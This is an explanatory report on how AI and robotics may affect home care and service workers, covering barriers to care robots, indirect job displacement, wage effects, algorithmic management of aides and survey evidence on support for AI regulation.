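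Just manufacturing enough robots would take years. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga report that about 16,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025. If that number doubled every year and every robot went to American home care, it would take eight or nine years to produce one for each of the country's 4.7 million aides. This estimate is rough, because one robot might do more than one aide's housework and production could more than double in a good year. But even after a very fast technical breakthrough, robots would probably not reach most clients until the 2030s.

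### Do people want a robot?

Household robots differ from factory robots in that the buyer lives with them. *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan* (Omori, Nagase and Usui, 2026) points out that they produce services for the household's own use, which makes safety a direct concern for the customer. Buyers also care whether a household robot is pleasant to be near, which doesn't matter to someone buying a car that a robot welded.

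For *Automation in Everyday Life*, Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2017 about a robot caregiver for older people. Fifty-nine percent said they would not want one for themselves or a family member, most often because it would lack human contact. Most respondents had never seen such a robot, and chatbots that hold a conversation have since become common.

Later work suggests that older people's willingness to accept help from a robot depends on the task. Ajaykumar and Huang (2023), in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home*, interviewed older people where they lived. Like earlier researchers, they found that people preferred physical help from a robot to social or care-related support, and wanted to stay in control of it. Individuals differed in what help they would accept, depending on their needs and limits.

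*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), a comparison of caregivers' views, found that participants rated robots for helping patients into bed worse than the other types. They recognised that such a robot could spare a patient embarrassment and make her less dependent on staff, but they thought it was especially dangerous. They seemed to find robots that supported a patient's independence more acceptable than robots that replaced a carer.

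Getting someone into bed is physical help, so the two findings seem inconsistent. The most likely explanation is that people are happy for a robot to carry their shopping but much less happy for it to lift them. The studies also had different respondents, and caregivers' answers may reflect concern about their own jobs.

Fear of injury would probably fade as a barrier sooner than the wish for human company. If a robot lifted people for several years without hurting anyone, clients would have less reason to fear it, but a client whose aide is her only visitor would still want the aide to come. Some clients may come to prefer a robot for the most intimate tasks. Many people are embarrassed to be washed by a stranger, and a robot can't judge them, though its cameras raise a separate privacy problem.

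The Japanese public seems open to home-care robots in general. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports a study led by the nursing researcher Sayuri Suwa, which found that people were willing to use the robots as long as they saw them as good for society. People can express this kind of approval without giving anything up, so it doesn't show whether they would choose a robot if an aide were available, or how much extra they would pay for the aide.

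That premium would keep people employed if robots became cheap. Suppose the hypothetical robot reached two-thirds of human speed and could do an hour of an aide's work for $11, while the aide still earned $17. A client who insisted on a person for ten hours a week would pay about $3,100 a year for that preference. Many retired professionals could afford this, but many people who now depend on publicly funded care could not, and somebody else would have to decide whether their preference was worth the money.

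### When the alternative is no care

Survey respondents can choose a care worker over a robot, but in practice a care worker may not be available. Brenda Marquis in New Hampshire couldn't find enough home care workers, so her choice was between a robot and doing even more of the work herself. Hundreds of thousands of Americans are on state waiting lists for home care.

People who sincerely prefer human care may still accept a machine when no worker is available. A man who would rather have an aide help him to the toilet may use a robot at three in the morning if he would otherwise have to wait until eight. Robots used in this way displace nobody, because no worker was doing the task.

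The effect on jobs could come later. Once clients have managed with a robot at night, a public agency short of money may ask why they need an aide during the day. Clients' preferences protect workers only as far as the payer respects those preferences. In the United States, Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, is the main payer for home care.

### What the law requires

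Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga tried to separate legal barriers from technical ones. They had three language models classify 23,850 work activities by the reasoning and physical abilities they demand and by whether any rule restricts the use of AI. About 40 percent of American working time went to activities that were entirely digital, required reasoning AI could handle, and faced no professional or legal restrictions. Professional standards blocked another 11.5 percent and statutes another 8.0 percent. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga expect such barriers to change more slowly than the technology, over years or decades.

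Those figures mostly cover computer work, and they measure whether AI could speed up workers, not whether it could replace them. The law affects the automation of bathing and lifting mainly through rules on staffing, training, injuries and payment.

**Staffing minimums** require a certain amount of human labour even when machines could do some of the work. California requires nursing homes to provide at least 3.5 hours of direct care per resident per day, including 2.4 hours from certified nursing assistants. A home with 100 residents therefore needs 240 assistant hours, or 30 eight-hour shifts, every day. It would still need all 30 if robots did the lifting. California also requires childcare centres to have one teacher for every four infants, regardless of the monitoring equipment they use.

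These rules can change faster than Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga suggest. In 2024 the federal government adopted a national minimum of 3.48 hours of nursing care per nursing-home resident per day. A judge in Texas struck it down in April 2025, and the government repealed it that December. The nursing-home industry had objected to the cost and said it could not find the staff; its objections were unrelated to robots. Japan, however, has relaxed a minimum specifically to reward the use of technology. Since 2024, some care homes that use sensors and similar equipment have been allowed to employ 0.9 care staff for every three residents instead of one.

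Staffing minimums also apply in institutions with many identical rooms, where robots would otherwise be adopted first. No such rule covers private homes, so a family may replace its aide, nanny or cleaner with a machine whenever it likes.

Licensing protects care workers much less than it protects better-paid professions. Federal rules require nurse aides in nursing homes to complete at least 75 hours of training and pass a test, but this requirement limits which people may do the job and was not written with machines in mind. Personal care aides have no federal training minimum, and cleaners generally need no licence. By contrast, Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars companies from providing therapy through AI without a licensed professional. The law gives counsellors in that state, whose conversation a chatbot can imitate fairly well, a legal barrier that aides lack.

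**Liability** law determines who pays when a robot injures someone. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers responsible for injuries from defects even if they were not careless. A company that sells a lifting robot in Europe must therefore expect to pay for falls caused by defects in its software, and it will pass the expected cost on to buyers. If insurance added $3,000 a year to the cost of a hypothetical robot that did 500 hours' worth of work a year, each hour's worth would cost $6 more.

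The cost of liability would be small for a machine that folds towels and large for one that lifts people, so it reinforces the existing difference between housework and bodily care. That cost should fall as insurers collect safety records. If the robots prove safer than aides who are tired or have bad backs, liability could eventually become a reason to use them.

**Public payment rates** may be the strongest of the four barriers in American home care. Medicaid commonly pays for personal care in 15-minute units, and federal law requires an electronic record of who provided each visit, where, and when it started and ended. An agency that sent a robot would have no worker to name in that record. If a robot shortened an hour's visit to 45 minutes, the agency would lose a quarter of its payment and still have to pay for the robot. Under these rules, saving labour benefits the state more than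 the agency that would have to buy the machine.

A state can change what it pays for without a technical breakthrough or a change in what clients want. In 2022, New York's Office for the Aging began giving older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot. Japan went further by subsidizing robots for nursing homes. Stanford (2026) presents these subsidies as evidence that robots can complement caregivers in countries with too few caregivers. But those homes were buying bed sensors and lifting aids, and a government that paid for robots in place of visits would give agencies an incentive to cut visits.

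## How job losses elsewhere reach care and service workers

Staffing rules and the high price of the machines can keep robots from replacing home care aides, but they don't stop a former receptionist from applying for an aide's job. Aides can also lose hours when a client's daughter loses her office job and can no longer pay for care, or when the state has less tax money for home care. How much this indirect displacement matters depends first on how many office workers AI has put out of work. Through late 2026, AI seems to have kept newcomers out of office jobs more than it has displaced existing workers.

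### Who has lost work so far

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed they were to language models, then compared how employment in each group had changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

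Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent.

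Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The reductions were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and base pay barely changed.

Most care and service jobs are on the growing side of this divide. Home health aides, childcare workers, maids, janitors, cooks and waiters are in the three less exposed groups, while customer service representatives and receptionists are in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found faster growth for mid-career and older workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than from textbooks. Experienced aides have plenty of this knowledge, but the result may not apply to them. The researchers measured tacit knowledge partly by how much experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires, and employers require little of either from aides.

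Experience also seems to protect people less in jobs that don't require a degree. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers are graduates, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. Many clerks work in these occupations, and they are more likely than young software developers to consider care work.

Women are more exposed than men at every age. In the government's American Community Survey, 41 percent of employed women aged 22 to 25 worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022, compared with 34 percent of men. Among the most exposed occupations in the payroll data, customer service employed the most women, and employment in exposed jobs fell more steeply for young women than for young men. Women also hold most care jobs, so the people losing access to office work resemble those already working as aides.

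The 19 percent figure probably overstates what has happened nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the payroll data, but only about 2 points behind in the government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ most for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the survey weights its answers may explain some of the difference.

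Adjusting for education also cuts the payroll gap from 18 percent to 9 percent. This may remove part of AI's effect, since language models do well with the kind of knowledge colleges teach. It may also remove the effects of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

### Why other studies found less

Anthropic studied unemployment instead of payrolls, and in March 2026 it reported no clear change. It compared workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI with workers whose jobs had no measured AI use. Unemployment had risen slightly more among the exposed workers since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was within the margin of error. The method could detect a gap of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar recession but could have missed a smaller effect.

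The Anthropic study's results for young people are closer to the payroll study's. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations fell by 14 percent, although this was barely statistically significant. Graduates who fail to get office jobs may go back to college or stay in café jobs, in which case the unemployment figures don't count them. Anthropic sells AI and so has an interest in finding little harm, but it used public data and reported the fall in hiring.

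*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that between 2019 and 2024 total employment grew by 4 percent in the 38 occupations where Microsoft's Copilot was most useful and shrank by about 1 percent in the 35 where it was least useful. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because workers under 26 are a small share of most occupations and a fall in their hiring may not show in the total. The pandemic also hit manual and in-person jobs hardest, and the figures end before AI agents were widely used.

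Later data mostly show slow hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) reported in November that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster. The Dallas Fed attributed lower employment among young workers in exposed jobs mainly to fewer people entering work from outside the labour force, such as students finishing college.

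*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than pre-pandemic growth would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may explain part of the shortfall.

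Two other findings suggest that AI isn't the only cause of the weaker job market. Borovičková and Macaluso found in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026) that unemployed people's chances of getting a job fell most in occupations exposed to AI, but in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) they calculated that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall decline. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

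The first people likely to compete with care and service workers are young people who never got an office job. They may choose different work from a 50-year-old secretary who has just lost a job.

### More applicants for the same jobs

Suppose former or would-be office workers start looking for work as aides. Let *s* be the resulting increase in the number of people willing to do the job at current pay, as a share of the existing workforce. The effect on pay depends on two elasticities. When pay rises by 1 percent, the number of willing workers grows by *e* percent (the supply elasticity), and the number of workers employers want falls by *d* percent (the demand elasticity).

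If pay changes by *w*, the number of willing workers changes by s + e × w and the number of jobs changes by −d × w. Pay settles where the two are equal:

s + e × w = −d × w

w = −s ÷ (e + d)

With s = 5 percent, e = 1 and d = 0.5, pay falls by 5 ÷ 1.5, or 3.3 percent, and employment rises by 0.5 × 3.3, or 1.7 percent. An aide earning $17 an hour would lose about 57 cents of that. Employment grows by less than 5 percent because some people, including some existing aides, won't do the work at the lower pay.

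Five percent of the aide workforce is about 235,000 people, equal to nearly a third of the office and administrative jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to disappear by 2035. The projected growth in aide jobs could easily absorb that many people over ten years, but a faster change would be harder to absorb. If AI eliminated a fifth of the country's roughly 19 million office and administrative jobs within a few years, and one in ten of those workers became aides, *s* would be about 8 percent and aides' pay would fall by more than 5 percent.

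A minimum wage limits the fall in pay but leaves some applicants without work. Suppose the legal minimum is $16.80, so pay can fall only 1.2 percent from $17. For every 1,000 aides before the change, employers now want 1,006, but 1,038 people want the job. Aides keep most of their pay, but 32 people can't find a job, and some of them may be former aides trying to return.

If a state pays for a fixed number of care hours, an agency can't sell more hours just because wages have fallen, so *d* is close to zero. The same 5 percent increase in applicants would then lower pay by 5 percent without raising employment. The state might save nothing, because the agency could keep the difference unless the state cut its rate or required the agency to spend the money on wages.

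Many agencies, however, can't fill the hours the state already pays for. Suppose an agency has funding for 110 aides at $17 an hour, but only 100 people will work at that wage and the state's payment rate is too low for the agency to offer more. If five newcomers apply, it can hire them all at $17. Nobody's pay falls, and more clients get care. The existing aides may still miss out on a raise, because a smaller shortage puts less pressure on the state to increase its rate.

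### Fewer paying customers

Office workers are also customers of service workers, and those who lose their jobs may start doing the work they used to pay for. A couple who lose one of their two salaries may cancel the cleaner and eat out less. They may also take their child out of nursery, since one parent is now at home all day. A daughter who loses her job might look after her father herself instead of paying an aide.

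Enrico Moretti's *Local Multipliers* (2010) found that each new manufacturing job in an American city led to about 1.6 more jobs in local services, and that jobs for skilled workers had a larger effect. Losing an office job may eliminate fewer service jobs than gaining one creates, because people who lose work can keep spending from savings and unemployment benefits. But the estimate suggests that a city with many well-paid office workers could also lose service jobs if those office jobs disappeared.

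Childcare is especially vulnerable to job losses elsewhere. Jessica Brown and Chris Herbst found in *Child Care over the Business Cycle* (2022) that employment in childcare reacts more strongly to recessions than employment in other low-wage industries, and recovers slowly. Care for frail adults is harder for families to cancel. An 84-year-old who can't wash herself needs the same help whatever happens to her daughter's job, and Medicaid may pay for it.

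AI could also increase demand for services. If it makes goods and office services cheaper, people who keep their jobs will have more money left for restaurants and cleaners. Shareholders will have more to spend too, although a household that gains a million dollars probably won't employ as many waiters as a hundred households that each gain $10,000. The effect on service jobs therefore depends on how much income AI generates and who receives it.

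### Less tax money for care

Automation can cut the taxes that pay for care, but the loss depends on what happens to the money employers save. An unmarried office worker who earns $60,000 pays about $5,000 a year in federal income tax, and she and her employer together pay about $9,200 in payroll taxes. If AI replaces her, the federal government loses about $14,200 a year in taxes on her wages.

Her employer saves her salary and its share of the payroll tax, about $64,600 in all. If it kept all of that as profit and paid the full 21 percent corporate tax rate, the government would get back about $13,600, nearly as much as it had lost. In practice the government would get less, because the employer has to pay for the AI, many companies pay less than the full rate, and some profits end up in other countries. The worker may also claim unemployment benefits or Medicaid.

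States are in a weaker position because most depend heavily on taxing wages and spending, and nearly all must balance their budgets. They also share the cost of Medicaid with the federal government. After the 2008 recession, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, counted at least 29 states that cut medical, home care or other services for older and disabled people. Extra federal money softened those cuts. Without similar help, a state that lost many office jobs could have more people applying to be aides while paying for fewer hours of care.

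### Do displaced clerks become aides?

Earlier computers shifted workers into services. In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013), the economists David Autor and David Dorn studied jobs that involve helping or caring for people, including cleaning, food service, childcare and home care. The share of American working hours in these jobs grew by 30 percent between 1980 and 2005, while computers were replacing routine clerical and factory work. Areas that had depended on routine work adopted computers faster, and more of their workers without a college education then moved into service jobs.

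Service pay rose faster than pay in other jobs for people with little education, although under the simple formula these extra workers should have pushed it down. Autor and Dorn argue that computers made goods cheaper and skilled workers richer, and that people spent much of the gain on services machines couldn't provide, so demand for service workers grew more than supply. AI may not have the same effect, because it can also do much of the work of the skilled employees whose spending supported service jobs after 1980.

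Autor and Dorn compared places, so they could not show whether the same people moved from clerical jobs to care work. Guido Matias Cortes followed individuals in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (2016). Among workers who left routine jobs, the more able tended to move up into professional and managerial work, and the less able down into manual and service jobs. In *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2017), Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that the groups who stopped doing routine work accounted for much of the growth in both low-paid manual and service jobs and the number of people without work. Some displaced clerks probably became aides, but others stopped working.

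A clerk who moved into care work today would often take a pay cut. The median customer service representative earns about $9,000 a year more than the median aide. A receptionist would lose much less, but she would trade desk work for lifting, driving and unpredictable hours. Someone in her late fifties with a bad back may prefer to retire early. The move may be easier for a younger receptionist at a clinic, who already knows patients and medical routines.

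Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre estimated in January 2026 that about six million American workers are highly exposed to AI and have a low capacity to adapt because of their age, savings, skills or local job market. Most are women in clerical and administrative jobs. These workers are the most likely to become aides, because they can't wait as long as others for another office job. Workers displaced by technology tend to earn less for a decade afterwards, according to Goldman Sachs research summarised by Whiteboard Advisors, so those who take care jobs may stay in low-paid work for years.

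Young graduates have more options. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close links to unions, shows job growth in the occupations they usually enter, but mentions a concern that more of them will end up in jobs that don't require a degree. A graduate who needs money while applying for office jobs is probably more likely to wait at tables than to become a care aide, so competition from these graduates should reach restaurants, cafés and shops first.

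### Aides who can't leave

The supply of aides can also grow without any clerks entering care, if fewer aides leave. Departures account for about 690,000 of each year's openings for aides. If a tenth of the people who now leave stayed because there were fewer reception and scheduling jobs to move to, the number of aides available would grow by about 69,000 a year, or 1.5 percent.

Industrial robots had a similar effect on careers. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) used more than 18 million American résumés to estimate what workers in each occupation could expect to earn over a lifetime, counting the jobs they might move to. One more robot per 1,000 workers in an area lowered this figure by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. About two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and a third from fewer moves into better-paid jobs. Expected lifetime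 earnings also fell for people in occupations that robots didn't directly affect.

Petrova and colleagues expect AI to disrupt careers in the same way if white-collar workers start competing for other positions, though their data end before generative AI and don't cover care work specifically. An aide, for example, might miss out on a job as a medical secretary that she would otherwise have got at 35. Standard measures would not capture this loss, because she would still be employed and her hourly pay might even have risen.

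### Have service workers' wages fallen?

Pay in low-paid service jobs grew quickly up to 2024, according to figures from Broady and colleagues. This suggests that displaced workers were not yet crowding into these jobs, since that should have slowed pay growth. The last column of the table adjusts the figures for consumer prices, which rose by about 23 percent.

| Occupation | Change in jobs, 2019–24 | Change in pay | Change in pay after inflation |
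|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwashers | −8% | +36% | about +11% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | −8% | +35% | about +10% |
| Restaurant hosts and hostesses | +1% | +33% | about +8% |
| Customer service representatives | −7% | +22% | about −1% |
| Telemarketers | −51% | +22% | about −1% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +3% | +8% | about −12% |

Employers struggled to find maids and dishwashers after the pandemic and had to pay more, which would explain why pay rose while the number of jobs fell. The study doesn't cover aides or childcare workers. More recently, a September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* story listed on the Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page described the job market for Americans without degrees as one of the best in years.

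By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, estimates that AI has cut real wages in exposed service occupations by 24.3 percent relative to less exposed ones since 2023. It gives childcare workers and waiters as examples of service occupations, which makes the estimate sound like a collapse in care and restaurant pay.

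The comparison is much narrower than that, between service jobs that score at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure of AI use and those that score lower. Most care, cooking and cleaning jobs would be in the lower group. The service sample has 239 observations, each covering one occupation in one year. Over 11 years, that is about 22 occupations, of which perhaps only a few are highly exposed. Edlich and Slok urge caution about this result.

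The paper's other estimates are also a reason to doubt this result. The same table shows a statistically significant fall in employment in exposed service jobs, although the paper's main finding is that AI had no detectable effect on employment. For blue-collar jobs, the estimate implies that employment in exposed occupations grew more than sevenfold relative to the rest. That estimate isn't statistically significant, but its size shows how unstable the method becomes in small groups.

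Even if Edlich and Slok's result for service jobs were right, it wouldn't be evidence that displaced workers are crowding into them. An influx of jobseekers lowers pay and raises employment, but they found that both fell. That would fit employers needing fewer workers in a few exposed service jobs. Edlich and Slok's claim would need support from larger wage data, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay between more and less exposed jobs. However, the payroll data Brynjolfsson and colleagues used exclude part-time workers and tips, so they are a poor test for restaurants.

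### Can short-staffed employers absorb the newcomers?

Care has room for many more workers. In one monthly jobs report described by Quartz, health care added 82,000 jobs and related care work added 42,000, nearly all of the roughly 130,000 jobs added across the economy. If displaced office workers filled vacancies that agencies can't fill, aides might have fewer rushed visits and more people would come off the waiting lists for home care.

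Nursing homes find it easier to hire when other jobs are scarce. In *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times* (2015), Ann Huff Stevens and colleagues found that American nursing homes had more staff when unemployment was high. Deaths among older people also fell then, and the researchers thought better staffing was part of the reason. When jobs are scarce, homes have more applicants and can choose people who are good at the work, and existing aides are less likely to leave.

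Recessions can also cut the money available for care. In *Are Recessions Good for Staffing in Nursing Homes?* (2018), R. Tamara Konetzka and colleagues studied nursing homes in California. As local unemployment rose, the homes employed more licensed practical nurses, who have about a year of training, but fewer registered nurses, who cost more. The homes' revenue also fell, which limited how far they could use the extra applicants to improve staffing.

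Higher pay can improve care without a recession. Krista Ruffini (2022) found that when minimum wages rose, American nursing homes kept their low-paid staff longer and had fewer safety violations and resident deaths. If displaced clerks kept applying for care jobs, employers might have less reason to raise pay. Many of the clerks might also leave as soon as office hiring recovered.

Governments can influence which of these outcomes is more likely. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. If that money paid for more hours of care at higher wages, demand for aides would rise along with the number of applicants. In the earlier example, where 5 percent more people apply, pay would hold steady if public spending made employers want 5 percent more aides at the current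 wage.

### Software that manages care workers

AI can change an aide's pay and hours even if nobody competes for her job. Home care agencies use software to plan visits, record when they start and end, and check that workers followed the plan.

Visit verification is one way this can cost a worker money. Medicaid requires an electronic record of each visit, which the aide usually creates by checking in and out by phone or app. *Electronic Visit Verification*, Alexandra Mateescu's 2021 report for the research institute Data & Society, describes aides who had to correct faulty records in their own time, or who waited for pay after the system flagged a legitimate visit. An aide who takes a client to the park, for example, may appear to be in the wrong place.

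Precise time records also let employers pay for less of the workday. Sian Moore and Lydia Hayes (2017) found that British home care employers used electronic monitoring to pay only for minutes spent with clients. Under that system, an aide who made eight half-hour visits with 15 minutes of travel between them would work 5 hours 45 minutes but be paid for four hours. At $17 an hour for the visits, she would earn about $11.80 per hour worked. The software makes it easy to separate travel from care, though it doesn't require employers to leave travel unpaid.

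Software can also reduce aides' hours by reassessing clients. In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled people on Medicaid would receive. The state cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32. Her aides lost 24 hours of paid work a week, even though no machine had taken over any of their tasks. A state court later blocked the system because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change.

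Gig platforms use software to allocate jobs. For *Uber for Nursing* (2024), Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda interviewed 29 nurses and nursing assistants who found hospital and nursing-home shifts through apps. On some platforms, workers bid against each other, and the shift went to whoever would accept the lowest pay. Workers also described fees, ratings that affected their access to shifts, and cancellations at short notice. Some valued being able to choose when they worked, which many ordinary care employers don't allow. The interviews can't show how common each problem is or whether these workers earn less than regular staff.

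Displaced office workers can also affect pay sooner when workers bid for shifts. An agency that pays aides a fixed hourly wage may take months to adjust it when more people apply, but on a platform, one more qualified bidder can lower the pay for that night's shift. Training and certification limit who can bid for nursing shifts, but almost anyone can sign up to clean houses.

Monitoring doesn't always reduce earnings. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing staff changed how they worked. Servers earned more in tips, because customers tip a percentage of the bill. A home care aide who completes her visits faster usually earns nothing extra, and if her agency pays by the minute, she earns less.

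## Whether a threat to one's job raises support for AI regulation

Care workers can lose pay or hours because of AI even if no machine does their work. Whether they want the government to do something about it is a separate matter. One common argument predicts that they will want this less than office workers do:

1. Some jobs are much more exposed to AI than others.
2. Workers know roughly how exposed their own jobs are.
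3. Workers who feel exposed want the government to regulate AI.
4. Support for regulation is therefore higher in exposed jobs, and care workers, whose jobs are less exposed, should care less about it.

Exposure scores support at least the claim that some jobs are more exposed to AI than others, but the argument's other steps are less certain. Its conclusion also assumes that people judge AI policy mainly by its effect on their own jobs. A care aide might instead support regulation because her daughter can't find office work, or because she doesn't want software to decide how many hours of care her client gets.

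Another difficulty is that "regulation" can refer to different government responses to AI. *Development controls* limit how companies build AI, *workplace rules* limit how employers use it, and *compensation* supports people who lose work, for example through benefits or retraining. A worker who fears for her job could want one of these and not the others, but many surveys cover only one.

### Do workers know how exposed they are?

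Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was 35 percent, but 18 percent of workers saw no risk and 38 percent put the risk above one half.

| Group | Average feared chance of job loss |
|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving workers | 47% |
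| Community and social service workers | just over 20% |
| Workers without a high school diploma | 56% |
| Workers with a college degree | 32% |
| Workers aged 24–28 | 41% |
| Workers aged 49–54 | 32% |

Low-paid workers were generally more afraid than well-paid ones, but their fears depended on the kind of work. Cooks and waiters were the most worried of the 23 occupational groups. Community and social service workers were among the least worried, though this group consists of social workers and counsellors, not aides.

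These fears look more like Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking, which gave most cooks and waiters a high probability of automation, than like today's language-model scores. That is understandable, because Golin and Rauh ran the survey in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and asked about robots as well as AI. A waiter whose employer had just installed ordering kiosks had some reason to worry. Graduates, whose jobs language models would soon affect most, felt fairly safe. The main exception was workers under 40 in the top tenth of earners, who put their risk at nearly 50 percent, while older workers who earned as much put theirs at less than 30 percent.

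People's sense of the risk in a given job also seems unstable. Golin and Rauh compared the average fear in each narrow occupation with the average from another survey in May 2020, and found a correlation of only 0.35. For broad occupational groups, it was 0.52. Chance explains some of the mismatch, since a narrow occupation may have had only a few respondents. But if workers in an occupation had a clear shared view of their risk, the averages from the two surveys should have matched more closely.

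By 2026 office workers seem to have become more worried than manual and service workers. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July. Forty percent of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 percent of manual and service workers.

That order matches measured exposure to language models. Jacobs, who works at Oxford University and at Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, calls the match complete. Two groups are too broad to show a complete match, however, because the white-collar group combines clerks with managers and sales staff, and the manual and service group combines aides with mechanics and farm workers. India may also account for part of the gap, since respondents there were unusually worried about automation and 84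 percent of them were white-collar, compared with 65 to 71 percent in the other countries.

Other evidence suggests that people do consider their own work when they judge their own risk. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 workers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. Workers' job characteristics predicted how much they feared that technology would make them unemployed, but not whether they expected unemployment to rise nationally. Among Americans, political views predicted both worries. So an aide can correctly feel safe in her own job and still expect national unemployment to rise.

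Many working-class Americans don't regard care jobs as safe from AI either. Justice Research Group polled about 2,500 working-class voters for Working Families Power, a progressive campaign group allied with the Working Families Party. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, majorities expected AI to hurt office workers, as well as retail and service workers, and a plurality expected it to hurt healthcare support workers. Many of these voters evidently don't draw the distinction that researchers do between a receptionist and an aide.

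Workers therefore have at best a rough idea of their exposure. Large groups such as office workers seem to have judged theirs more accurately since 2022, but a researcher can infer little from this about what a particular aide believes.

### Does fear for one's job change what one wants?

People who fear automation want different policies from those who don't. In Golin and Rauh's survey, workers who saw no risk to their jobs favoured an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain of losing their jobs favoured a rate of about a third. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found in December 2025 that people who expected AI to affect them badly more strongly preferred regulation that puts safety ahead of innovation.

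These links don't show that fear causes the policy views. Difficulty learning new skills, for example, might lead a worker to fear automation and, separately, to want a larger welfare state. Researchers try to isolate the effect of fear with a *survey experiment*, in which they give randomly chosen groups different information and compare their answers. Because the information is assigned at random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the information.

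Golin and Rauh told half of their respondents what workers in similar jobs had guessed about their own risk in the 2020 survey. This was bad news for respondents who had guessed a lower risk for themselves and good news for those who had guessed a higher one. Respondents who heard a figure 50 to 100 percentage points above their own guess raised their preferred tax rate by 4 points and more than doubled the basic income they wanted the government to pay. Bad news also made workers more inclined to join a union, but not to retrain. The effects differed little between respondents who were told the figure came from expert economists and those who were told it came from people like themselves.

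The experiment shows that a threat can raise demand for compensation. But a gap of 50 points or more is a very large shock, and Golin and Rauh didn't ask about regulating AI. Their closest question was about taxing the income that robots generate, and they combined it with other questions into one index of support for redistribution.

Other experiments found smaller effects, or effects on different policies. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019), Baobao Zhang told Americans how automation threatened jobs. Respondents came to see a greater threat, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration didn't change. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a Spanish experiment by Aina Gallego and colleagues (2022), in which information about technological risk left support for compensation unchanged but increased support for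 slowing technological change. Slowing technological change is closer to regulation than anything Golin and Rauh measured, and the result suggests that researchers who ask only about benefits and taxes may miss other policies that frightened workers want.

Arntz and colleagues told some respondents about a study in which robots had not reduced total employment. This lowered worry about national unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average respondent from the 50th to the 44th percentile of worry. The effect on policy views varied with people's existing attitudes toward technology. Optimists wanted less government intervention, people with neutral views wanted slightly more, and pessimists' policy views did not change.

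Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, came closest to testing the argument, because they asked about regulation and varied whose jobs were described as at risk. One group read about technology's effect on routine, repetitive work, another about its effect on white-collar thinking work, and a comparison group read something unrelated. If self-interest matters, office workers should respond most to news about office work. On average, all kinds of respondents reacted only modestly.

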